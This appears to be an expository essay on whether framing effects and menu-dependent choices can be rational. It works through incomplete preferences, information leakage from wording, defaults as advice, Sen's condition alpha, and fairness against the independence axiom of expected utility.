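Bermúdez objects to ordinary cyclical preferences because a person who has them will always prefer some other option to the one she picks. Dohrn argues that even if people do have quasi-cyclical preferences, they face the same problem when they have to act.

His example is Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Valjean can give himself up to save a man who faces punishment for Valjean's old offences, or he can stay hidden, keep supporting a town that depends on him, and save a dying woman, Fantine, and her child. He spends a night looking at the choice in one way and then the other. Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to think about a hard decision. But suppose that at dawn Valjean prefers giving himself up under one description and staying hidden under another. Whichever he does, he knows that there is an alternative he prefers. If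 he acts on whichever description he happens to have in mind, his decision is an accident. If he has a good way of telling which description he should act on, he can form a single preference and no longer needs the other.

Bermúdez told Dohrn that a person acting on such preferences may not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way. This makes it easier to believe that people have such preferences, but it also weakens the case that the preferences are rational.

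The same problem affects Bermúdez's more everyday applications. A woman who would rather have $10 today than $11 tomorrow may find waiting easier if she thinks of it as resisting temptation. Dohrn accepts that this is a sensible technique, but he argues that it works because she gives up her preference for the $10. If she kept both preferences, he says, she would have no more reason to wait than to take the money. Likewise, two people whose car is stuck in a snowdrift may both start digging once they ask "what is best for us?" instead of "what is best for me?" Here too, the new preference can replace the old one.

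### When there is no ranking

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with Bermúdez that framing effects can be rational, but they offer a simpler explanation. Description invariance assumes that a rational person has a complete ranking, in which she either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. In such a ranking, if she is indifferent between a mug and $7, she must prefer $7.01 to the mug and the mug to $6.99. Ties will therefore be rare, and one option on a menu will usually be the best. If she chooses differently when only the wording changes, she must have chosen a worse option at least once.

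But few people's values are that exact. Perhaps the mug is worth between $5 and $10 to her, and no figure in that range is the right one. Then she has no preference between the mug and $7, and she still has none if the offer rises to $8. If she takes the mug under one wording and the $7 under another, neither choice is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why rationality should require more precise values.

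They give a similar example with two attributes. A tenant scores flats for quiet and space, in that order, and one point of quiet is worth between two and three points of space to her. A (5, 5) flat is better than a (4, 6) flat, because the second gives up a point of quiet for only one point of space. But neither (5, 5) nor (4, 7.5) ranks above the other on her values, because the two and a half points of space gained for the lost point of quiet fall inside the range.

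Rankings can also have gaps because values conflict. Sher and McKenzie's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either leave to fight the Nazis or stay to support his mother. He ranks the options one way as a citizen and the other way as a son, and he has no higher principle for choosing between the two rankings. Sher and McKenzie think he needs to enter into both points of view, as Bermúdez recommends. They have no theory of how he should then reconcile the two, and they describe this part of rationality as "more art than science".

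Agamemnon looks more like this student than like a man with quasi-cyclical preferences. He ranks the sacrifice above refusal as a commander and below it as a father, and he may have no overall ranking. If so, Dohrn's objection does not apply to him, because whatever he does, he does not prefer the alternative, all things considered. Dohrn mentions that forming no preference may be a rational response when considerations cannot be compared. This reading keeps most of what is attractive in Bermúdez's view but drops the claim that a rational person can prefer an act to its alternative and the alternative to the act.

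Incomplete preferences do not excuse choosing an option that is worse, by a person's own values, than another available option. For example, they do not excuse the respondents who chose the worse of Tversky and Kahneman's two pairs of gambles, because anyone who wants more money ranks the other pair higher, however vague her values are.

A series of choices can also go wrong even when each choice is permissible by itself. Suppose the tenant exchanges her (5, 5) flat for the (4, 7.5) flat, and then exchanges that for a (4.9, 5) flat. Her values do not rank the two flats in either exchange, yet she ends up with less quiet and the same amount of space as she started with. To avoid this, she has to remember what she has already given up. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people with incomplete preferences must sometimes let their past choices guide their next one.

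It can also be hard to tell who qualifies for the excuse. A patient's values and the medical facts may determine which of two treatments is better for her, even if she can't work it out. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish her from someone whose values don't determine an answer. But both may choose one treatment on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and an observer who sees only the switch can't tell them apart.

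Neither gaps nor ties in people's rankings explain why so many people switch in the same direction. Sher and McKenzie suggest that a description can draw attention to one set of values, as a letter from his mother might do for Sartre's student. McKenzie and colleagues admit that showing that any particular framing effect arises this way would take much more work.

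## What does a speaker's choice of words tell the listener?

A listener can often infer from a speaker's wording how something compares with others of its kind, or what the speaker thinks of it, even if another wording would have stated the same facts. Such inferences could explain why a change of wording shifts so many people in the same direction, which gaps in people's rankings cannot explain. They would also make some framing effects legitimate, since someone who has learned something new has a good reason to change her mind.

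Most of the evidence comes from attribute framing, in which people judge one thing by one figure, rather than choosing between two programmes as in the disease problem. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat".

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed a stricter standard called information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Whatever she can infer from that choice is information leakage.

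In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can learn different things from logically equivalent descriptions. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but the listener knows only that somebody said one or the other, and people may say "75% lean" in different circumstances from those in which they say "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie conclude that rationality requires the same decision only when two descriptions are information equivalent.

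In an experiment, the wording is uninformative because the experimenter assigns it at random. But the participants usually don't know this, and they have spent their lives listening to people who choose their words for a reason.

### Half-empty cups and loaded dice

The psychologists McKenzie and Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to name whichever part of a whole is larger than it was before, or larger than they would expect, and that listeners are sensitive to this habit. Together these claims make up the reference-point hypothesis.

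*Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes one of their experiments. Mary leaves a glass in her kitchen, returns to find its contents changed, and says how full or how empty it now is. Participants then said whether the glass had been full or empty before. The table gives the percentage who thought it had been full.

| What the glass now holds | Mary used the word "full" | Mary used the word "empty" |
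|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 35% | 94% |
| Half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

In every row, more people thought the glass had been full when Mary used the word "empty", although the difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Those who heard "half full" split evenly. This could mean that the phrase had no effect on their guesses, or, if people expect a glass on a kitchen table to get emptier, that it made them more likely to guess the glass had been empty. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every participant heard one word or the other. Fisher notes that later studies also found stronger inferences from "empty", probably because it is the less usual word.

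McKenzie and Nelson also tested speakers, who were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started out full. Sher and McKenzie then repeated the test with real events and with words that are neither good nor bad. They gave each participant a die with one black side and five white sides, or the reverse, and asked them to describe six rolls. Some dice were secretly weighted so that black came up more or less often than the sides would suggest. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83 percent of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks. Only 36 percent of those whose die had five black sides did so, since they would have expected more than three blacks.

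To test listeners, the researchers set out one full glass and one empty one. They asked each participant, "just to get things started", to pour half the water from the full glass into the empty one, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the task.

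A speaker's wording can also reveal approval. In a 1989 study, people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate for both. Participants were much more likely to report the successes if the team was brilliant. A manager who reads about a team's successes therefore has some evidence that the report's writer thinks well of the team.

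### What a recruiter can learn from "made 40%"

A basketball recruiter reads that a player made 40 percent of his shots, but she doesn't know whether that is good for his league. The colleague who wrote the report does know the league, and could have said instead that the player missed 60 percent. How much should the choice of wording affect her opinion of the player?

As an invented example, suppose 100 leagues each have a player who made 40 percent of his shots. That rate is above average in 50 of the leagues and below average in the other 50. Colleagues use the word "made" for 80 percent of the above-average players and 40 percent of the below-average ones.

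- The above-average players produce 40 reports that say "made", and the below-average players produce 20. Of these 60 reports, 40 are about above-average players, so the probability that the player is above average rises from 50 to 67 percent.
- The other 40 reports say "missed". Only 10 are about above-average players, so the probability falls to 25 percent.

If an above-average player is worth 8 out of 10 to her and a below-average one is worth 4, she should rate the first player at about 6.7 and the second at 5. She then shows a framing effect of 1.7 points without making a mistake.

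The direction of the shift does not depend on these numbers. Sher and McKenzie show that the wording is evidence whenever speakers are more likely to use it in one situation than in the other. However, the size of the shift depends on what the recruiter already knows. If she had been 95 percent sure that the player was above average, the two wordings would have made her 97 and 86 percent sure. If she had known the league's average, neither wording could have changed her estimate.

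What a word choice tells the listener also depends on speakers' other habits. In *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021) investigated a tendency to name the larger of two parts. Misses are the larger part of this player's record, so a colleague might write "missed 60%" without meaning anything by it. Suppose colleagues use "made" for only 50 percent of above-average players and 10 percent of below-average ones. Then "made" raises the probability that the player is above average to 83 percent, while "missed" lowers it only to 36 percent. The recruiter learns more from "made" because it goes against the habit.

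### Does the inference cause the judgment?

An ideal listener could reason this way, but real listeners may not. An older explanation, associated with the psychologist Irwin Levin, is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. Fisher objects that this explanation does not extend to neutral words, such as the names of the colours on a die. But it could still explain part of the effect when the words have pleasant or unpleasant associations, as "made" and "missed" do.

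Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, describes two experiments, published with colleagues in 2017, that tested the inference directly. In the first, some participants read what share of his shots a player had made, or what share he had missed, and estimated how well players usually shoot. The researchers passed each estimate to another participant, who read a full description of the player that favoured neither word. The second group rated him more highly if their estimate came from someone who had read "made". They had not seen the different wordings themselves, so the inferences alone were enough to produce a framing effect.

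This shows that the inference can cause the judgment, but not that it usually does. The first group drew an inference because the researchers asked for one, and a person who is only rating the player may never think about the average. The second experiment partly addresses this. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less to learn from the wording, showed a smaller framing effect for the player but not for a medical treatment. This suggests they were not just more careful readers.

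If framing effects come from inference, people who are good at inferring what a speaker's wording implies should show them more. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys set the standard. Participants read a report of equal results in mathematics that mentioned either girls or boys first, and then said who was naturally more skilled. They also took a test of their ability to pick up such implications. In one part, they read that a journalist privately believed one fictional group to be better runners than another, and predicted which group he would mention first.

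In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, those who followed the hint in the mathematics report had answered 80 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for the rest. The same relationship appeared when the report was about groups with no stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. This is only a correlation, but one would not expect it if the effect came from careless reading.

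However, a listener can correctly infer what a speaker believes and still have little reason to believe it too. A reader of the mathematics report may correctly conclude that its writer thinks boys are better, but the report describes the test scores of about seven million pupils, which showed no difference between girls and boys. The writer's private belief adds little to that evidence. Some participants seem to have recognized this. When the groups were girls and boys, the framing effect was smaller among people who named one of these sentences as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

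### When the wording is uninformative

A more demanding test is to tell people that the wording carries no information. Leong asked 439 students to imagine that they were recruiters looking at a player's file. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report shots made or shots missed, and the other half read that a computer had chosen at random. An ideal listener in the second group would ignore the wording, because a random choice gives no information about the league. But the students rated the player more highly when they read "made 40%" than when they read "missed 60%", and there was no sign that the difference was smaller when a computer had chosen.

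A second experiment had the same result. In it, 436 students imagined that a friend in a supermarket read them the label on some ground beef. In some versions a tear had removed either the lean figure or the fat figure, so the friend could easily give only the other one. This should have made the friend's wording less informative, but the framing effect did not shrink. In a third experiment, with 381 students, the effect did not grow when the friend went out of his way to give the figure missing from the label.

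Leong suspects that people draw these inferences so quickly and automatically that what they know about the speaker doesn't interfere. He quotes Sher and McKenzie's comparison with Bob, who may know that the corners of Sue's mouth turn up because of a nervous disorder and still have the impression that she is happy. This is plausible, but Levin's explanation predicts the same results more simply, since "made" sounds pleasant whoever or whatever picked the word. These three experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

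A student who believes that a computer chose the word "made", and still rates the player more highly because of it, has no good reason for doing so, which bears on whether the effect is a bias. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) compares framing effects to a drawing of two tables whose tops are identical on the page. One looks longer because the visual system treats the drawing as a view of solid furniture, and with real furniture it would usually be right. The comparison is a good defence of listening for hints, but the student's rating is still a mistake, as is seeing one tabletop as longer.

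Leong also found a setting in which people did stop drawing the inference. He paired 146 students for a computer game about two cups. The speaker saw both cups and sent one of two messages, which described the target cup by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether the target cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden one. In the first 16 rounds both players scored when the guess was right, but in the next 16 the speaker scored only when it was wrong.

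| | Both gain from a right guess | Speaker gains from a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker says "full" when the target cup is the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker says "full" when the target cup is the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "empty" | 33% | 50% |

Once speakers had a reason to mislead, their wording no longer depended on the hidden cup, and listeners stopped relying on the wording. So people can ignore wording, at least when they have an opponent and learn after every round whether they guessed right.

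Listeners in the game guessed a fact, while participants in the basketball experiment said how much they valued something, so the two can't be compared cleanly. The wording of the question also mattered. When Leong asked another 49 pairs, all with shared interests, how the hidden cup compared with the target, the usual code and its reverse each accounted for 40 percent of rounds. Some of the agreement in the main game may therefore have come from matching "full" in the message with "fuller" in the question.

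### The disease problem again

Information leakage explains the disease problem less well than it explains ratings of beef or basketball players. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, the experimenter describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Leakage could explain why people switch only if speakers who describe both programmes in terms of lives saved tend to know or believe something that favours the certain one, and researchers have not established that they do.

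In experiments they call preliminary, Sher and McKenzie found a hint that speakers' wording reflects their preferences. They gave people a full description of the sure programme and the gamble, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee in their own words. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. For a committee member who initially had no idea which programme the speaker preferred, hearing the sure programme described this way would raise the probability that the speaker preferred it from 50 to about 63 percent. But whatever their preference, most speakers described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, so their descriptions did not resemble either version of the original problem.

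David Mandel's explanation concerns the numbers instead. If people read them as minimums, as some may do with the basketball player's figures, the two versions describe different sure programmes:

- "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 of the 600 survive, and perhaps more.
- "400 people will die" means that at least 400 die, so at most 200 survive.

The gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions, and "at least 600" of 600 people can only mean all of them. Suppose a reader thinks the sure programme will save between 200 and 300 people in the first version and between 100 and 200 in the second. She might then expect it to save about 250 people in the first version and about 150 in the second. Even if she cares only about the average number of survivors, she should choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. These choices are consistent,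 and prospect theory isn't needed to explain them.

In a 2014 study, Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers. When the description gave only one of the two figures, 64 percent said they had read it as "at least" and 30 percent as "exactly". The usual framing effect appeared among the first group but not the second. In another experiment, he added these words to the problem, and the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly". His account predicts this, because the word rules out any additional survivors. But the test that Joe and Leif described on their blog, Data Colada, contradicts his account, and Fisher cites a 2016 study by Chick, Reyna and Corbin that also failed to confirm Mandel's results.

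In 1995 Anton Kühberger, like Druckman, removed the effect by giving both figures for the sure programme. This is weaker support for Mandel than it looks, because the longer description not only rules out the "at least" reading but also puts a gain and a loss side by side. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, notes that mixing positive and negative wording may weaken a framing effect by itself. Adding the word "exactly" is a better test because it changes only the reading of the number, but the results of that test conflict. Probably some people switch programmes because they understand the numbers differently, and they are blameless, while others understand the numbers the same way both times and switch anyway.

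### Defaults as advice

People can also infer advice from the way a form is set up. In the United States nobody counts as an organ donor without signing up, while in some other countries everyone does unless they opt out. Far more people count as consenting donors in the opt-out countries. The effort of opting out explains part of this, but people are more likely to end up with the default even when changing it takes no more effort than keeping it.

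McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein suggested in 2006 that people treat a default as a recommendation. They told some participants that policymakers had made "organ donor" the default, and others that the default was "not an organ donor". Participants in the first group were more likely to think that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. In another of their experiments, participants played the policymaker. Those who were willing to donate, or who thought that people ought to, were much more likely to make donation the default. So the inference is sound, at least when whoever set the default was free to choose it.

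It also affects what people do. Leong describes a game in which one player set a default and another decided whether to accept it (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2020). Deciders accepted the default 90 percent of the time when the two players' interests were aligned, but only 58 percent of the time when they conflicted. Much of the default's influence therefore came from trust in the person who had set it, which deciders withdrew when they had reason to. Someone who keeps a default because she never noticed the box is not following advice, even if she ends up with the same choice as someone who is.

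A default can also change what people infer about someone from her choice. Signing up as a donor looks more generous than not opting out. In five experiments, Leong and his colleagues let people choose which default they would face before making a decision that others would see. Participants tended to pick a default they would have to switch away from if the decision would reflect well on them, and one they could leave in place if it would reflect badly. For someone who cares about her reputation, agreeing to donate under one default is not quite the same outcome as agreeing under the other.

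## When may the available options change what a person should choose?

Adding an option to a menu may change what a person should choose from the other options. She may learn something about them from the new option, it may change what she expresses by her choice, or she may be following a sensible rule that depends on what is on the menu. Choices like these are menu-dependent, meaning that a person's choice between two options changes when a third is added or removed. The standard theory of choice classifies them all as inconsistent.

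### Condition alpha

The principle they violate is called contraction consistency, or condition alpha in Amartya Sen's terminology. Let C(S) be the option that a person chooses from a menu S, and let T be a shorter menu made up of options from S. The condition is:

if C(S) is in T, then C(T) = C(S)

If a person chooses a dish from a long menu, she must also choose it from any shorter menu that still includes it. Crossing out dishes she didn't want should make no difference.

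If she obeys condition alpha on every possible menu, she chooses as if from a single ranking. We can find the ranking by offering her everything, recording what she takes, removing it, and repeating with the rest until nothing is left. The highest-ranked option on any menu is one she already chose when all the others on that menu were available, so the condition requires her to choose it again.

Three well-known characters break the condition. The diner comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), and the cake-eater and the invited guest come from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993).

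| | Shorter menu | Choice | Longer menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner | Chicken, steak | Chicken | Chicken, steak, frog's legs | Steak |
| Cake-eater | Small slice, medium slice | Small slice | Small, medium and large slices | Medium slice |
| Invited guest | Tea, going home | Tea | Tea, cocaine, going home | Going home |

None of them chooses the added option, yet each one switches because of it.

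### Why they switch

The diner doubts that an ordinary restaurant can cook a steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs. Some invented numbers show why he is right to switch. Suppose he values a good steak at 10, a bad one at 2, and chicken at 6 in any restaurant. He should then order steak if the restaurant is more than 50 percent likely to be good. Before he sees the menu, he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is good. He also believes 30 percent of good restaurants serve frog's legs, but only 5 percent of other restaurants do.

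- If frog's legs are on the menu, the chance that the restaurant is good rises to 80 percent. Steak then has an expected utility of 8.4, and he orders it.
- If they are not, the chance falls to about 33 percent. Steak has an expected utility of only 4.6, and he orders chicken.

The diner's ranking of the three meals never changes. The guest reasons similarly about a man she has just met. When he offers her cocaine, she learns something about him, and she would rather not have tea with a man like that.

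*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) separates the cake-eater's case from those of the diner and the guest. The diner cares whether the restaurant is good, and the guest cares whether his host uses cocaine. Both concerns can be described without mentioning a menu, so the menu is only evidence about them. The cake-eater learns nothing from the third slice, but he thinks it is rude to take the largest one. Which slice is largest depends on the other slices on the plate, so his concern is itself about the menu.

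Part of his concern may be about the act of choosing. If his host put the largest slice on his plate, he could presumably eat it with a clear conscience. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe a newspaper reader who picks the government's paper when many are on sale. The government then bans every paper except its own and one that mostly supports it, and he stops reading newspapers in protest, though the official paper may be no worse than before.

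A rule can also depend on the menu for reasons unrelated to what a choice expresses. Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose he wants to keep the larger shortfall as small as possible, and he can give Ann and Ben 10 and 0 points, 6 and 6, 4 and 8, or 0 and 10. He picks 6 and 6, which leaves each of them 4 points short. If the 10-and-0 settlement becomes impossible, the most Ann can get is 6. Choosing 6 and 6 would then leave Ben 4 points short and Ann none, so the arbitrator moves to 4 and 8, which leaves each of them 2 points short.

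This violates condition alpha, and it is less obviously reasonable than good manners. Ann loses 2 points because a settlement that the arbitrator was never going to choose was removed. Someone who thinks this is unfair is objecting to the arbitrator's rule, which he applied correctly both times.

### Sen's critique and the reply to it

Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but ordering chicken from one menu and steak from another is a contradiction only if we assume something about what the diner wants. An observer who thinks the cake-eater cares only about cake will find his choices inconsistent, while one who knows he also cares about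 manners won't. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen accepts that there are still practical reasons to use conditions like alpha, but he thinks any defence of them that ignores people's aims is bound to fail.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that the choices in Sen's examples look inconsistent only because Sen leaves crucial features out of his descriptions of the options. If the cake-eater's rule is to take the second-largest slice, the description of each slice should include its rank by size. The medium slice is the largest of two but the second-largest of three, so the options on the two plates are not the same. Neumann insists that an adequate description need not include any norms. It should include only the facts a person needs to apply his rule, such as "largest", and leave out verdicts such as "greedy".

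Restricting the descriptions to facts is useful because an observer can check whether a slice is the largest but may not agree that taking it is greedy. But she still has to decide which facts to include. If she puts the whole menu into the description of every option, no pattern of choice can violate condition alpha, which is the emptiness problem again. If she includes only the facts that matter to the cake-eater, she has to know what matters to him.

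Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this point about their version of the reply, which is more general than Neumann's. They treat an option on two menus as the same unless it differs in a feature that the person's concerns refer to. They prove that choices that violate condition alpha under the original description can satisfy it under the new one. But they think this supports Sen, since a theorist can't construct the new description until she knows the person's concerns.

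Even knowing the norm may not be enough to tell whether someone's choices are consistent. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed crossing out whatever the norm forbids and applying condition alpha to the remaining options. This works for the cake-eater, who, without the largest slice, has only the small one left on the first plate and takes the larger of the two left on the second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey their norms. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango from a tray, although he would politely leave the last pear. To call him consistent, one must know how much he cares about manners as well as what they require.

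Neumann and Sen therefore disagree less than they seem to. Neumann can keep condition alpha as a test of whether people follow their own rules, and he accepts that this makes it a "less aggressive" notion of consistency. Sen is right that we can't apply the test to someone until we know what that person's rule is.

### Counting the rankings

We might still learn something from the choices alone. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who sees what a person picks from every possible menu but knows nothing about the options. They propose counting the fewest rankings needed to explain the picks, where a ranking explains a pick if it places the chosen option above everything else on that menu. Someone who obeys condition alpha needs only one ranking, while the diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one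 for menus without.

With enough rankings, an observer can explain anything. If there are N options, N − 1 rankings always suffice:

1. Take an option that the person does not choose from the full menu, and call it b.
2. For each of the other options, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second.
3. When she picks an option other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains her choice.
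4. When she picks b, something must be missing from the menu. The ranking headed by a missing option puts b above everything that is left.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, almost every possible pattern of choice needs all N − 1 rankings to explain it. If someone chose at random from menus drawn from 50 dishes, explaining her choices would almost certainly take 49 rankings. If two rankings can explain a person's choices, those choices are very orderly, and she probably has some system.

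The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a poor guide to whether those choices make sense, though. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice follows one simple rule, but explaining his choices takes three rankings for a set of eight slices and ten for a set of a thousand. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs nearly as many rankings as someone who chooses at random. A superstitious diner who orders steak whenever he reads the word "frog" needs only two, the same number as Luce and Raiffa's diner. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. They agree with Sen that a theorist who learns of a missing motive should add it to the description, whether or not the choices looked inconsistent without it.

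### What a product range tells a buyer

Shoppers are often in the diner's position, because a shop's range is evidence about products they don't know well. In the compromise effect, a product becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. Psychologists usually treat this as irrational, but *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) showed that a fully rational buyer could behave this way if she knows how her tastes compare with other people's but not which product would suit her.

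Suppose a woman is buying a raincoat and has no idea how waterproof it needs to be. She does know that she walks in the rain slightly less than most people, which puts her at about the 40th percentile of buyers. She assumes that the shop chooses its range to suit its customers, with each coat meant for an equal share of them.

- If the shop sells coats rated at 5,000 and 10,000 millimetres, each is meant for half the buyers. She is in the lower half, so she takes the 5,000 coat.
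- If it also sells a 20,000 coat, each is meant for a third of the buyers. She is now in the middle third, so she takes the 10,000 coat.

She violates condition alpha by choosing the 10,000 coat from the longer range and rejecting it in the shorter one. But she has a good reason, since the longer range is evidence that people like her need more protection than she had thought.

The number of similar products may also be informative. In *Discriminating Consumer*, Bertini, Wathieu and Iyengar report three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people were willing to pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when there were many similar products to choose from. They suggest that buyers who see many similar products infer that other people care about the differences, and conclude that quality matters more than they had thought.

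These inferences are sound only if the product range reflects what customers want. In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) worked out when this is true in a market where firms know how buyers reason. In his model, the range gives buyers useful information, and the compromise effect can arise even though they are rational. But a firm may exploit their reasoning by adding a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality that makes no profit itself but increases demand for the firm's other products. If the raincoat buyer suspects that the 20,000 coat is there for this reason, she should give it less weight.

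Kamenica's model can also explain why a smaller range sometimes serves buyers better. In a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why we like middle options small menus*, he notes that a buyer who doesn't know which variety she likes has to choose at random. If a shop with only a few varieties stocks the most popular ones, a random choice there is more likely to suit her.

### Supplying the information separately

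If a menu affects a person's choice only by giving them information, it should stop affecting the choice once they have that information from another source. Suppose a friend who knows the restaurant has already made the diner 95 percent sure that it is good. With the same numbers as before, finding frog's legs on the menu would raise this to about 99 percent, and not finding them would lower it to about 93 percent. Steak is the better order either way, so his choice should no longer depend on the menu. If he still ordered chicken from the shorter menu, his choice would need some other explanation.

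One can also run the test in reverse by giving people the information without the longer menu, which should change their choices just as the menu did.

Sher and McKenzie tried this reverse test in *Options as Information* (2014). Participants set salaries for one or both of two applicants for a programming job. One applicant had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both applicants offered more to the one with 70 programs, but among people who saw only one, the applicant with 10 programs received higher offers. Those who saw only one applicant also estimated how much experience applicants typically have, and their estimates varied widely depending on which applicant they had seen.

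The researchers then gave these estimates to new participants as background information. Each participant saw only one applicant, but the same reversal appeared. The applicant with 70 programs received the higher offers when the estimates came from people who had seen both applicants, and the lower offers when they came from people who had seen only one. So the inferences alone were enough to produce the reversal, without any change in the available options.

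This does not show that the effect would disappear if everyone had the same information. The closest evidence is about wording, where the basketball experts who already knew how well players usually shoot were less affected by "made" and "missed". For menus, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) estimated how much of the effect inference could explain in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*. They asked people to place the available products on a scale of price and quality, then used the answers to predict how far the menu would shift choices through inference alone. The prediction accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories.

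The remaining third may not be bias. The cake-eater would also fail the test, because he already knows everything about the slices and still switches. Finding out whether manners explain his choices would require changing whether the norm applies, for instance by letting him choose when nobody else wants cake.

Some people may also have no ranking of the options, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that condition alpha, like description invariance, assumes that people have one. The tenant who scores flats for quiet and space, for example, has no preference between a (5, 5) flat and a (4, 7.5) flat. Suppose she takes the first when only those two are available, but the second when the agent also shows her a (4, 7.4) flat. By her own values, neither choice is worse than the alternatives. But unless she learned something about the market from the third flat, it gave her no reason to switch,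 so her menu-dependence is harmless but not legitimate.

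## Can fairness or regret justify breaking the rules of expected utility?

Fairness can justify breaking the rules of expected utility if the person cares about how a decision is made as well as who ends up with what. Regret is a weaker justification, because it is a feeling she might prefer not to have. Some philosophers add a third motive, caution about gambles whose outcomes vary widely. All three can lead people to violate independence, the axiom that a possibility shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them.

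### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin. Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that many people would think the toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance. In Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, the good is a kidney. In Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

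Her preference conflicts with independence. Compare two plans:

- On heads Abigail gets the treat, and on tails Benjamin does.
- Benjamin gets it on heads and on tails.

The plans differ only if the coin lands heads, and she is indifferent between the children, so independence requires her to be indifferent between the plans. But she prefers the first plan, the coin toss, to the second, which gives Benjamin the treat either way. Calculating expected utilities doesn't justify her preference either. If the treat is worth 10 to her whichever child gets it, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving the treat to Benjamin.

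The usual repair is to add "was given a fair chance" to the description of the outcome. Suppose "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is worth 12, as is the same outcome for Benjamin, while a treat handed over without a toss is still worth 10. The toss then has an expected utility of 12, so the mother maximises expected utility by choosing it. The fair chance is what Broome calls a justifier, and it is more convincing than most because a child who had no chance has a complaint that a child who lost a fair toss does not.

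After this repair, independence has the odd implication that the mother must be indifferent between giving the treat to Benjamin and tossing a fair coin that gives neither child a fair chance. Such a toss is impossible. As with Maurice's imaginary choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, the repair preserves the axiom by applying it to options that nobody could offer her.

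Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes alone and give up independence for society's preferences. They prove that a preference for tossing a coin in such cases, together with some milder conditions, leads to a formula containing squares or products of people's expected utilities. A simple formula of this kind is:

score = a + b + a × b

Here a and b are the two children's expected utilities, with the treat worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving the treat to one child without a toss scores 1, because the other child's expected utility is 0. A fair toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, and a toss weighted two to one in either child's favour scores about 1.22. The formula therefore favours the fair toss, even though fairness is not part of any outcome's description.

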